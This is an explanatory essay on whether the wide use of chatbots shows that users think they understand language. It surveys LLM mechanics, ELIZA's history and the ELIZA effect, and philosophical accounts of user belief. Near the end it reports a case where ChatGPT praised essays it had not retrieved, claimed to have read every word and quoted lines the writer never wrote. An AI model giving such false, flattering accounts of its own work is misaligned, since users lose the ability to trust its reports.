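# Does the popularity of chatbots show that users think they understand language?

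## The argument from popularity and the terms it uses

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, used simple pattern matching. Today's chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and are then trained further to give useful answers. The public adopted them quickly. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit study of chatbot interfaces, cites a company figure of 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone in October 2025.

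It is tempting to read a belief off a number like that. In full, the reasoning has two steps, which together make up the popularity argument:

1. Very many people use chatbots, so users take chatbots to understand language.
2. Chatbots do not understand language, so the public is mistaken about AI.

The inference from use to belief is about people, and no fact about the inside of a neural network can support it. It needs a link between using a chatbot and holding a particular view of it. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 per cent of adults believe that chatbots understand language. If 60 per cent of believers and 60 per cent of everyone else use a chatbot, then believers make up 30 per cent of users, the same as their share of the population, and the size of the user base gives no information about belief. If 60 per cent of believers but only 20 per cent of the others use one, believers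 make up 56 per cent of users. A count of users is compatible with both cases, so somebody has to ask or observe people to find out which is real.

To show that users are wrong, a critic needs an account of what understanding is, evidence that chatbots fall short of it, and evidence that users credit chatbots with understanding in the same sense in which the critic denies it. Even then, this one mistake would not be enough to show that users are "mistaken about AI" more broadly. A person could be wrong about whether ChatGPT understands a sentence and still have a good idea of which tasks it does well and where it makes things up.

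### How a chatbot produces an answer

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) gives a simple account of how these systems work that is sufficient here. When a user types "What is the capital of Spain?", the software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them to the model, along with any earlier conversation and some standing instructions from the company. The model returns a probability for each token that could come next. A decoding rule then picks either the most likely token or a random one, with likely tokens favoured. The software adds that token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

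The probabilities come from pretraining. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in its training text, and the training procedure adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was 0.5, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. After training, the weights stay fixed. A chatbot seems to remember what a user wrote ten minutes ago because the software feeds the earlier text back in. Some products also keep notes or profiles outside the model and insert them when they seem relevant.

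A model that has only been pretrained continues text and is not yet much of an assistant. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, and on human ratings, which push it towards the kind of answers that people prefer. Lin stresses that this training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so the helpful manner is part of the model rather than a layer over a neutral core. This matters for the popularity argument because users are reacting partly to product decisions. On Lin's account, the training and the design of the interface encourage first-person, reassuring replies, which strengthen the impression of a single subject with beliefs and feelings.

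Current chatbots also search the web and operate other tools. The model can output a search query instead of an answer. The software then runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model goes on predicting from there. Tools can change performance a great deal. In one case that Lin cites, an OpenAI model called Codex, with access to genetic databases, scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

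"It only predicts the next word" is true of each call to the model, but it is a poor guide to what the whole system can do. Lin counts it as a misconception when people use it as a full account, and also counts as a misconception the opposite view that chatbots think as humans do. Describing the mechanism is not enough to show that chatbots do not understand.

### Use, reliance, social behaviour and belief

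People discussing the popularity of chatbots tend to conflate at least four things a person can do with one. Using a chatbot means typing something in and reading the output. Relying on it means acting on that output. Behaving socially toward it means thanking it, apologising to it or losing one's temper with it. Believing something about it, such as that it understands, is a state of mind that may or may not show in the other three.

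Ezra Klein, a columnist at the *New York Times*, both used a chatbot and relied on it when he needed a camp for his children on two odd days. He gave GPT-5 the details, got almost a dozen options, found that all of them were real, and enrolled the children in one. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, take the story as a sign that ordinary users suppose that a chatbot's sentences have their usual meanings. Klein read the names as names of actual camps and the descriptions as true or false of them. This seems right, since it is hard to see how anyone could book a camp otherwise. But this is a belief about the words, and Stone and Stojnić separate it from the question of whether the chatbot itself means anything. They think that a sentence can have a meaning without a mind behind it. Klein did write that GPT-5 "found" the camps, but they point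 out that people also speak of what a blood test or a search found. One columnist's anecdote cannot show how common this is, but it does show that someone can use a chatbot, rely on it and take its words at face value without committing himself on whether it understands.

The widespread use of older machines doesn't show that users think they understand language, either. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, mentions automated ticket-booking systems, which customers go along with to get their tickets, though they may not believe that a person is at the other end. Pocket calculators are even more popular. People type in sums, trust the results and read the marks on the display as numbers, yet nobody concludes that the public thinks calculators understand arithmetic. A defender of the popularity argument could reply that chatbots are different because they converse. That may be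 right, but the argument would then rest on chatbots' ability to converse rather than on their popularity.

How much people rely on a chatbot's advice also doesn't show whether they think it understands language. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, an article for general readers, describes an experiment in which people estimated quantities with advice that ChatGPT had generated beforehand. Some saw only a number, some also saw an explanation, and some could ask for one. Participants gave the advice more weight than their own first estimate. Explanations, and the chance to request them, raised that weight, while explanations that hinted at poor quality lowered it. The experiment measured how far people followed the advice, and a participant could give it the same weight whether they thought of ChatGPT as a very good reference book or as a colleague.

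What users believe still matters, however. The same article argues that people form a working theory of what such systems know and can do, often an inaccurate one, and that the theory shapes how they act. It also treats saying "thank you" to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, as a possible clue to how people think about machines, though it may also be a habit of speech, like swearing at a car that won't start.

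### Three senses of "understand"

Even a user who says outright that a chatbot understands has not yet said anything definite, because the word covers several things.

*Functional understanding* is the ability to respond to language correctly and flexibly across many tasks. Suppose a traveller asks a ticket clerk for "two returns to Leeds, back on Sunday", then changes the return to Monday and adds a child, and gets the right tickets each time. The clerk understood in this sense, whatever else was going on in their head. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines the idea in terms of a domain, which is a set of questions. To understand the domain is to be able to answer those questions satisfactorily. A tester can usually only ask a sample of them and estimate how well the rest would be answered, because the set is too large to go through and often infinite. A good explanation helps because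 it in effect answers many similar questions that the tester never asked.

*Semantic understanding* is a grasp of what words mean and refer to, which goes beyond producing suitable replies. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) focuses on this kind of understanding and examines how the models represent the meanings of words and sentences. In *What are large language models doing*, Frankish (2024) gives the example of a person who reads that a forest contained elm, ash and beech trees. The person follows the sentence well enough, but could not pick out an elm or say how it differs from a beech. Frankish says that this is understanding "sort of". Semantic understanding therefore comes in degrees, and plenty of competent speakers have only a little of it for many of the words they use.

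*Felt understanding* is a conscious experience that includes sympathy with the speaker. When a woman tells a friend that her father died in the night, and he feels some of what she is going through, he understands her in this sense. A letter of condolence from an insurance company does not understand her in this way, however apt its wording.

The borders between these terms are open to dispute. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, use the word "tickle" to illustrate one side of a debate that still divides specialists. On this view, an LLM can use the word but has never had the sensation, and understanding a tickle means connecting the word with the sensation, not just with other words. If that view is correct, semantic understanding of at least some words requires having felt something. People who think meaning lies in a word's use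 and its relations to other words will not accept this.

People can seem to agree or disagree about whether chatbots understand language when they are using "understand" in different senses. A user who says "it understood my question", and means that the answer fitted, is making a functional claim. A critic who replies that the machine feels nothing has not contradicted the user. Both are right if, as Lin holds, current models have substantial functional understanding within bounded domains but lack the human, experiential kind.

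### Turing's forecast and later versions of the inference

The idea that public talk about machines reveals public opinion about them predates chatbots. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person using only typed questions. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling them apart correctly after five minutes. He also predicted that by the end of the century "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed so much that one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted".

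The use of words can change without opinion changing, although Turing pairs them in that sentence as though they would change together. People may come to say that a phone is "thinking" when it is slow, and expect no contradiction, without changing their view of phones. Jack Copeland's introduction to the paper quotes Turing's friend Robin Gandy, a mathematical logician, who thought that Turing meant the forecast partly as "propaganda", to persuade people to take machine intelligence seriously. Turing also did not think that common usage could settle whether machines think. If it could, a Gallup poll would answer the question, and Turing called that absurd. A poll is a good way to learn what people believe, but not whether the belief is true.

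No author seems to argue outright from the number of chatbot users to what those users believe. The popularity argument works more as a background assumption in commentary, and the writers who come close to making it mostly rely on other grounds. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* gives its usage figure directly before remarking that many users anthropomorphize chatbots, that is, ascribe human characteristics to them, but the reason it gives is the chatbots' command of language. The newsletter essay *Language Is a Poor Heuristic for Intelligence* says that most people see fluent text and wrongly assume that the program comprehends what they write and what it replies. It also argues from fluency, and it gives no count to support "most people". The technology site Futurism reported "alarming misconceptions" among ChatGPT's most active users, based on a survey about consciousness that the University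 of Waterloo announced as showing what most of the general public thinks. A survey is the right kind of evidence, though asking people about consciousness is different from asking them about understanding language.

Some writers do defend the charge of error. *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) calls the belief that LLMs understand language false, and suggests that it comes from the ELIZA effect, the tendency to credit a conversing program with more understanding than it has. The paper gives no measure of how many people hold the belief. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further and argue that a chatbot's sentences have no literal meaning, because meaning requires intentions that the models lack. But they accept that the outputs are useful and that people can gain true beliefs, even knowledge, from them, so someone could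 agree with the whole paper and still use ChatGPT daily.

Mallory rejects the argument that users are deluded because they give meaning to meaningless chatbot output. One reason is that if everyone who converses with a chatbot believed it to be an agent, this would be a mass delusion, possibly the largest ever, and Mallory finds it more plausible that people are playing along. This reasoning starts from the same fact as the popularity argument, that chatbots are widely used, but reaches the opposite conclusion about what users think. It is only a judgement of plausibility, since a very large number of people can share an error.

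## ELIZA and the popular chatbots before language models

The idea that people readily credit a conversing program with understanding goes back to ELIZA, and mostly to stories its author told about it. Weizenbaum built the program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the mid-1960s. Users typed a sentence or two on a typewriter linked to a distant computer, which typed back a reply. ELIZA was a general engine that ran "scripts", lists of rules that anyone could rewrite. The famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who mostly reflects a patient's statements back to the patient. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that he chose the psychiatric interview because one party can pose as knowing almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that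 the psychiatrist has a purpose in asking.

### How ELIZA produced a reply

A script contains keywords, each with patterns for taking a sentence apart and templates for building a reply from the pieces. In a pattern, 0 stands for any number of words, including none. In a template, a number stands for the piece of the sentence in that position. ELIZA scans the sentence, swaps "I" and "you", picks the highest-ranked keyword, and tries its patterns in order until one fits.

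In the sample conversation that Weizenbaum published, a woman types "He says I'm depressed much of the time." The script printed at the end of Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* turns this into a reply as follows:

1. The scan finds one keyword, "I'm", and replaces it with "you're".
2. The pattern (0 YOU'RE 0) splits the text into "He says", "you're" and "depressed much of the time". A special rule drops the first piece, expands "you're" to "you are", and passes the result to the rules for the keyword "I".
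3. The first pattern under "I" looks for "want" or "need" and fails. The second looks for "you are" followed at some point by "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" or "sick". It fits, and piece number 5 is "depressed".
4. The first template for that pattern is (I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE 5), so the typewriter prints "I am sorry to hear you are depressed".

The woman then types "It's true. I am unhappy." The program finds no keyword before the full stop and discards "It's true". The rest becomes "you are unhappy" and fits the same pattern as before. The program uses the templates in turn, so it now takes the second one and prints "Do you think coming here will help you not to be unhappy". The replies look to a reader like a therapist moving from sympathy to a question about the treatment only because Weizenbaum listed the two templates in that order.

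If a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA prints a stock remark such as "Please go on" or uses a sentence it has saved. Earlier the woman had typed that her boyfriend made her come here, and because the sentence contained "my", the program saved a reworked copy. Near the end she types only "Bullies". The program finds no keyword, so it retrieves the copy and prints a question about whether that has "anything to do with the fact that your boyfriend made you come here". This is the most impressive line in the conversation. Weizenbaum (1967) wrote in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that it was also the only one with any real connection to what had gone before, since every other reply responded only to the previous sentence.

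The largest keyword dictionary anyone had tried for ELIZA by 1966 held about 50 words. Weizenbaum thought the crucial test of understanding was whether a listener could draw valid conclusions from what they were told, and ELIZA discarded nearly everything it was told. He wrote that one of the program's main objectives so far had been to conceal its lack of understanding.

Weizenbaum was more generous about a later version of ELIZA. A user gave it formulas for the areas of a circle and a sphere, said that a ball had a radius of 10, and asked for the ball's area. The program asked whether it should treat the ball as a circle, and the user said no. It then asked whether to treat it as a sphere, the user said yes, and it calculated an area of 1256.6. Weizenbaum argued that people feel understood when the other party asks relevant questions and solves the problem, and that by those criteria his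 programs had "understood what they were being told". This is a claim about functional understanding in a very small domain. Nobody takes it as a sign that he was deluded about computers, and we should interpret the same claim from a user in the same way.

### What Weizenbaum reported about users

The 1966 paper has one sentence of evidence about belief. Weizenbaum wrote that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, but he did not say how many, who they were, or what he had told them beforehand. These subjects mistook a program for a human, and someone who feels understood because they think a person is typing in another room has not formed the opinion that programs understand.

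The story of the secretary first appears in the 1967 paper. She had watched Weizenbaum work on the program for a long time and asked to try it. After a few sentences, she asked him, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" Weizenbaum added that "of course, she knew she was talking to a machine". He took the episode as a sign of how well the program kept up the illusion of understanding.

Weizenbaum told the story again in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason* (quoted in Berry and Ciston, 2024). He still says that the secretary "surely knew it to be merely a computer program", but he makes stronger claims around the story. He writes that he was startled by "how quickly and how very deeply" people became emotionally involved with the computer, and by "how unequivocally they anthropomorphized it". He had not realised that a very short exposure to a fairly simple program could produce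 "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

A delusion is a false belief, and it is hard to find one in the case of the secretary, the only individual in the passage. By Weizenbaum's own account, she knew she was typing to a computer program. Her request to be alone shows that she wanted privacy from her employer, but people also want privacy when they write in a diary, and they don't think the diary understands them. She may have been moved by the exchange, half believed in it, or engaged in make-believe, as some philosophers would now say, but Weizenbaum doesn't report asking her.

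Later versions of the story tend to leave out that she knew. A page at Seton Hill University quotes a retelling by Richard Wallace, who wrote the later chatbot A.L.I.C.E. In his version, the secretary is outraged to learn that Weizenbaum can read the logs of all conversations, and the lesson is that a simple program could easily deceive "a naive user".

Intimate conversation is also an unreliable sign of belief. Weizenbaum reports that first-time users of DOCTOR were told to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, pretend they were talking to one, and never leave the role. If they did leave it, the replies quickly got worse. So at least some of the people who confided in the program were doing what the experimenter had asked them to do.

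All of this comes from one observer, who wrote the program and held firm views about the subject before he wrote it. In a 1962 article on a program that played a board game, he argued that anyone who makes an "artificially intelligent" program sets out to fool people. He proposed measuring success by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by the time they took to catch on, but he never published such a figure for ELIZA. His reports that people became absorbed in the program are believable and numerous enough to take seriously. The word "delusional" is his interpretation, and he didn't measure anyone's beliefs to support it.

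### What historians have added

For about fifty years, hardly anyone could check these accounts against the original program. In 2021 the cognitive scientist Jeff Shrager and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley found a printout of the code among Weizenbaum's papers. According to *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025), the papers also included many previously unseen conversations, some of them edited by hand.

The conversation with the young woman exists in several versions. Berry and Ciston compared them and concluded that Weizenbaum had tidied the text before he published it. In a typescript of March 1965, she hopes to get along with her father, and her mother does not appear. In the 1966 paper, she hopes to get along with her mother. Berry and Ciston think that Weizenbaum probably drew on more than one conversation, and that the woman is possibly a composite. Later writers have often merged her with the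 secretary, though Weizenbaum does not say in his text that they were the same person. The dialogue's uncertain origin doesn't matter much for understanding the mechanism, since the printed rules do produce the replies traced above, but it matters more to anyone who reads the dialogue as a record of how one real user behaved.

Berry and Ciston also point to the enthusiasm of psychiatrists, who were far from naive. Weizenbaum told the writer Pamela McCorduck that many psychiatrists around Cambridge, Massachusetts, had become "instant converts" and pressed him to develop the program for therapy. Again, their enthusiasm was about what the program might do for patients, not whether it understood them.

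Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret, and misinterpret, what a machine prints, and never meant to build a chatbot. Shrager points to the title of the 1966 paper, which describes ELIZA as a program "for the study of" communication between man and machine, and to a signed outline in the archive for a second paper about experiments on understanding and misunderstanding. This reading competes with Weizenbaum's own account to McCorduck in the 1970s, in which he described the psychiatric setting as a convenient place to keep up an illusion. The outline makes Shrager's reading quite plausible, but Weizenbaum could have had both aims.

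The 1966 paper proposed two experiments that would have been very useful here. The first would let subjects think that a human was replying, then make the program's performance steadily worse until they stopped believing it. The second would tell subjects that they were talking to a machine and find out what the conversation led them to believe about it. As far as Shrager could establish, Weizenbaum ran neither. Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital used ELIZA to study conversation between two parties, and noticed that its plausible replies often set off disputes about whether the computer was intelligent. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel and his coworkers looked more directly at how people made sense of a machine's replies, but never published the work.

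Shrager also disagrees with describing users as deluded, because people constantly assign meaning to what they read and could not hold a conversation otherwise. They often get the meaning wrong and usually correct themselves easily. Weizenbaum had described much the same process in 1966. A speaker assumes that the other party has background knowledge and insight, and keeps assuming it while the replies can be made to fit, but will not defend the impression "against all odds". On this description, a few bad replies can destroy a user's feeling of being understood by ELIZA.

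### From anecdotes to the ELIZA effect

ELIZA became well known largely through copies. Soon after the 1966 paper, Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote a version in Lisp, which spread through the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977, just as the first mass-market home computers arrived, the magazine *Creative Computing* printed a version in BASIC by Shrager. It took up a couple of pages, and hobbyists typed it in line by line. Shrager thinks it may be the most copied program in history, with hundreds of descendants. The hobbyists enjoyed the program even though they had seen all its stock replies before running it, which weakens the argument that popularity shows users think chatbots understand language.

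The copies also gave people a narrower picture of the original ELIZA. In the introduction to their book *Inventing ELIZA*, Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) count at least five major versions of the program and several scripts besides DOCTOR, including one for teaching mathematics. The public mostly encountered DOCTOR, the therapist script, along with Weizenbaum's stories about the people who talked to it.

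By the 1990s, writers had turned the stories into a general claim about people. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter discussed the "Eliza effect" in *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies* (1995). Berry and Ciston quote him defining it as people's susceptibility "to read far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols", especially words, that computers put together. One of his examples is a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU", which a naive observer might take for gratitude. The sociologist Sherry Turkle defined the effect as a tendency to "treat responsive computer programs as more intelligent than they really are".

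Hofstadter's definition is about reading understanding into a text, which is close to believing something about its source, whereas Turkle's is about how people behave toward a program. The secretary fits Turkle's definition better. The cash machine may fit neither, since customers regularly read "THANK YOU" without concluding that the machine is grateful. Turkle had watched people use ELIZA and wrote in *The Second Self* (1984) that many avoided questions that would confuse it. To do that, they must have had some idea of its weaknesses.

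Hofstadter's definition also judges users to be mistaken, in the words "than is warranted". That judgment is easy to make for ELIZA, which had almost no understanding. But saying that ChatGPT users show the ELIZA effect assumes that they credit it with more understanding than it has, which is what the second step of the popularity argument is supposed to establish.

Some people do seem to have believed, mistakenly, that ELIZA had solved the problem of understanding natural language. The University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a lecture summary of Weizenbaum's 1976 book, lists this belief among three reactions that shocked him. The other two, people wanting private conversations with ELIZA and therapists suggesting automated therapy, are not beliefs about understanding language. The mistaken belief is also about the state of a science, and someone could hold it after reading about ELIZA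 without ever using it.

### Popular systems that handled language poorly

ELIZA had few users, at least in the 1960s. Commercial chatbots and voice assistants later reached far more people, but before 2022 most of them could do little with sentences their designers had not planned for. SmarterChild, which ActiveBuddy launched in 2001, appeared as a contact in instant-messaging programs. It looked up weather forecasts and film times and made small talk, often by deflecting. Its founders have said it had about 30 million users.

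Apple built Siri into the iPhone in 2011 and said in January 2018 that people were actively using it on more than half a billion devices. Amazon introduced Alexa in 2014 and said in January 2019 that it had sold more than 100 million devices with the assistant built in. Both figures come from the companies themselves and are counts of devices, not people.

Alexa's add-on programs give an idea of how such assistants worked. A developer defined a set of possible requests and wrote sample phrases for each, with gaps for the details, such as "set a timer for {duration}". When a user asked for a ten-minute timer, the software chose the request that matched best and filled the gap with "ten minutes". This was much more flexible than ELIZA's patterns, and the software could act on the result. But if the user added that the timer was for large eggs straight from the fridge, it still ran for ten minutes.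 Users only had to trust the result, as they would with a pocket calculator, and didn't need to think the software understood them.

XiaoIce is a harder case, because people talked to it for company. Microsoft released it in China in 2014. It took many replies from a stock of human conversations and generated others with a neural network. Its designers, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020), reported in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce* that it had communicated with more than 660 million users and averaged 23 conversational turns per session, the measure they had set out to increase. A long conversation is better evidence of interest than the sale of a loudspeaker, but it doesn't show whether users felt understood, found the replies funny, or were lonely and glad of an answer.

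A toy can be popular and inspire strong feelings without anyone believing that it understands language. The Tamagotchi, an egg-shaped virtual pet that the Japanese company Bandai launched in 1996, had a tiny screen and three buttons. The owner fed the creature, cleaned up after it and could let it die. Bandai sold about 40 million in the first few years, and children mourned the ones that died. Owners had no way to say anything to a Tamagotchi, so none of them could have thought that it understood what they said.

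Siri and XiaoIce could converse, unlike the Tamagotchi or a pocket calculator. Each reached hundreds of millions of devices or users, though both handled language far less well than ChatGPT does. So even a machine that talks can become hugely popular without being very good at talking.

### What a case report can support

The secretary's case is enough to show that an adult who knew how ELIZA came about could still want to be alone with it. It also gave researchers something to investigate, and the experiments Weizenbaum sketched were a sensible way to start.

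The ELIZA reports don't give the total number of users, so they can't show how common any reaction was. If five people refused to accept that the program was not human, that would be half of ten users but only one per cent of five hundred. The reports also favour striking reactions, because Weizenbaum wrote down what startled him and would probably have left out users who typed a few sentences and lost interest.

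More cases like this would not settle what users believed, because a person might ask for privacy whether they think the machine understands, are playing along, or have not considered the matter. To find out, someone had to ask users the question Weizenbaum raised in 1966, which was what people come to believe about a program after being told it is a machine.

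## Philosophical accounts of what chatbot users believe

Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what chatbot users believe, mostly without asking users. Nobody disputes that people type questions in ordinary language, read the replies as ordinary language and often act on them. Philosophers explain this behaviour by attributing different states of mind to users, ranging from mass delusion to good judgement.

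### The delusion thesis

The delusion thesis is the view that people who treat chatbot output as meaningful speech hold a false belief about the chatbot. Mallory, who rejects it, sets out the reasoning behind it in three steps:

1. Chatbot output is meaningless.
2. People ascribe meaning to it.
3. Therefore people are deluded.

Mallory's example of the view comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), a well-known critique of large language models. They warn that people tend "to impute meaning where there is none", which can mislead both researchers and the general public. Stone and Stojnić quote a later passage explaining that people do this because they expect words to come from somebody who wanted to convey something, even when a model produced them. If nobody meant anything by the words, the meaning that readers seem to find in them is "an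 illusion".

But an illusion, unlike a delusion, need not involve a false belief. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. Chatbot text may likewise sound like somebody talking, even to a reader who is sure that nobody is. Even if Bender, Gebru and colleagues are right about how the text strikes people, what people believe would still be an open question.

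The claim that the output is meaningless needs an argument, since most readers would say that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" means something whatever produced it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a speaker's intentions fix what words mean on a given occasion. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", thinking it is the animal, when everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. They think most people would call her statement false, even though her listeners would naturally take her to be talking about the cricket bat. So what "bat" meant depended on what she had in mind. They extend the point to all words, because any string of letters could mean many things, and only a speaker's intentions tie it to one set of conventions. For example, "boot" in "There is something in the boot" means footwear in Canadian English but can mean part of a car in British English.

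The other half of their argument is that an LLM has no such intentions. Each token has a number, and "bat" gets the same number in a text about caves as in one about cricket. If a model intends anything, they say, it intends to predict tokens. The point about "bat" overlooks that the fixed number is only the starting point. Stone and Stojnić explain that the model then builds a representation of each word that varies with its context, so "racket" near "tennis" is represented differently from "racket" near "din". This shows that a model can distinguish the two words spelled "racket", but not that it intends to use either.

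Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain how people find meaning in a chatbot's output without concluding that those people are deluded. They imagine that Sita comes across an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like the sentence about the bat. She reads it automatically, in effect pretending that a speaker of English wrote it, but when pressed she "will readily agree" that the trail itself means nothing. They think that people read chatbots in the same way, and they call the result "ersatz meaning". So even if the output is meaningless, people who ascribe meaning to it aren't necessarily deluded, because they may be pretending.

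### Make-believe

Mallory develops this idea using the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of fiction. In Walton's theory, a game of make-believe has rules about what the players should imagine, and a prop is a real object whose features help determine what that is. If leaves serve as cups at a children's tea party and the wind blows one away, a guest has lost her cup, although none of the children decided this. It doesn't matter whether a prop had a maker or what the maker intended. Walton imagines cracks in a rock that happen to spell out a story about three bears, and thinks people could enjoy the story while knowing nobody wrote it.

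For Mallory, the text on the screen is the prop. When the words "Madrid is the capital of Spain" appear, the user should imagine that a character has said so. The character is as fictional as Sherlock Holmes. Its skill with language comes from the model and its training data, just as Holmes's cleverness came from what Conan Doyle knew.

People can learn facts from such games of make-believe. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot learns where it is by imagining Italy as a boot. Similarly, a person can ask Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso, pretend that somebody has answered, and learn that it is Ouagadougou. How far to trust the answer is a separate question that depends on how the system works.

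Mallory also suggests a way to tell belief from make-believe. A belief affects a person's other beliefs, plans and worries, while make-believe has little effect outside the game. Anyone who really believed ELIZA's therapist was an intelligent being would have thought they were meeting a new form of life, and might have felt uneasy about switching the computer off at night. Weizenbaum reported no such thoughts or unease in his secretary.

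The main argument for the account is that chatbot users either believe they are dealing with agents, which would be a mass delusion, or only make-believe it. Mallory finds make-believe more plausible, other things being equal. On this argument, wide use counts against belief, because every new user would make the supposed delusion bigger.

The number of chatbot users is weak evidence either way. If ten people each had an independent one-in-ten chance of making a certain mistake, the chance that all ten made it would be one in ten billion. But chatbot users' mistakes are not independent, because they read the same kind of fluent text with similar reading habits. If the text and these habits mislead one person, they will probably mislead many others, so a billion people may be almost as likely to share a mistake as ten people are.

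The two options also don't cover every possibility. A user may believe that a chatbot understands questions in the functional sense without thinking of it as an agent. Someone who only wants a recipe may never have considered whether it is one. And believing that chatbots are agents is a delusion only if they are not agents, which some philosophers dispute. Mallory doesn't claim that all users are engaging in make-believe, and accepts that a person arguing with a bot on Twitter may really think it is human.

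Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, a book-length defence of the view that chatbots have minds, argue that users do not recognise themselves as pretending. If users are asked whether Claude really answered their question or they are only pretending that it did, they will say that it really answered. Children at a tea party, by contrast, can step outside the game and admit that the cup is a leaf. Cappelen and Dever add that pretending takes effort, so people stop after a while, and that it leaves players free to change the rules. When a stick that serves as a sword breaks, the children can decide that the sword has broken or carry on as if nothing had happened, but no user decides that Claude's sentence about Madrid will count today as a question about Hitchcock films.

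The point about freedom is weak, because people who treat Italy as a boot aren't free to move Crotone to the heel either. Players who want to learn something from a prop have to keep the rules fixed. The point about what users would say is more serious. Mallory could reply that people make believe without noticing, as the paper's treatment of pocket calculators suggests. Mallory holds that using a calculator successfully requires make-believe, because the machine itself produces only marks. But if reading "12" on a display as a number is make-believe, then users can make believe while holding almost any opinion about whether chatbots understand. This reply answers the objection, but it means we can infer much less from the account about what users believe.

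### Meaning without a mind

Stone and Stojnić think that the trouble starts with a mistake about language. They set out three claims that cannot all be true:

- Chatbot sentences have meanings.
- A sentence has a meaning only if whatever produced it had a suitable intention to communicate.
- Chatbots have no such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give up the claim that chatbot sentences have meanings, and Cappelen and Dever give up the claim that chatbots lack intentions. Stone and Stojnić keep both claims and reject the link between meaning and intention, which they think does not hold even for people.

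Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by mistake. The contestant never intended to say anything about rats, yet the sentence is false rather than meaningless, and the contestant loses the point. In another example, a doctor points at a room and says "She should receive her medication in two hours", but the doctor's watch has stopped and the patients have swapped rooms. The nurse treats the wrong patient at the wrong time, and can fairly claim to have followed the instructions. The words had a meaning that the nurse could work out, though it wasn't what the doctor had in mind.

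Sita's bat seems to support the opposite conclusion, since most people think her word meant what she intended. Stone and Stojnić can accept that judgment. They hold that "bat" the animal and "bat" the piece of equipment are different words that sound alike, and that what Sita said depends on which one her mind selected as she spoke. This selection is automatic and usually matches the speaker's intention, but sometimes, as with the rats, it does not.

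People have long read text that no one composed at the time, such as bank form letters with the customer's name filled in and railway station signs that software updates. A passenger who reads that a train is twelve minutes late takes the words in their usual sense without supposing that the sign understands trains. The sign is a useful comparison for what chatbot users have to believe, but Stone and Stojnić do not use it to explain why chatbot output has meaning. The sign's designers decided which phrase would report which fact, so their intentions can account for its meaning. Nobody at the company behind Claude decided in this way what it would output about Madrid. Stone and Stojnić prefer to compare chatbots with a chess program, whose moves are real chess moves although the program does not intend to follow the rules.

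In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by applying theories of how words, rather than thoughts, get their meaning. One of these, Gareth Evans's account of names, distinguishes people who keep a name in use because they know its bearer from people who pick the name up from others. Most people who use the name "Napoleon" have only picked it up, yet they still refer to him. Grindrod thinks that an LLM can use names in this borrowed way, though it cannot keep a name in use as those who know the bearer do. Its words get their meaning from an existing language, so it does not need a mind to give them meaning.

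This account requires less of users than the others do. Ezra Klein, for example, did not need a theory of GPT-5 to use it to book his children's camp. Stone and Stojnić infer from what people write about their experiences that nonspecialist users "certainly" take a chatbot's words in their ordinary sense.

A chatbot's words can't be separated from the system when they are about the chatbot itself. Stone and Stojnić describe a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in 2025. She wanted ChatGPT's help in choosing essays to send to a literary agent, and asked how it would know which were the strongest. It replied that it would read them as an editor would. When she sent a link to the first essay, ChatGPT praised it as "stunning" without having retrieved the text. Later she grew suspicious and asked whether it was actually reading the essays. It answered that it had read every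 word, and quoted lines she had never written.

Guinzburg understood the sentences correctly, but they were false, and anyone who trusted them would have come to believe that ChatGPT had read and appreciated the essays. So a user can start with only a belief about what words mean and end up with a belief about the machine, because the machine's output includes descriptions of itself. Guinzburg kept asking questions to check this belief, which shows that it can be tentative.

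### The intentional stance

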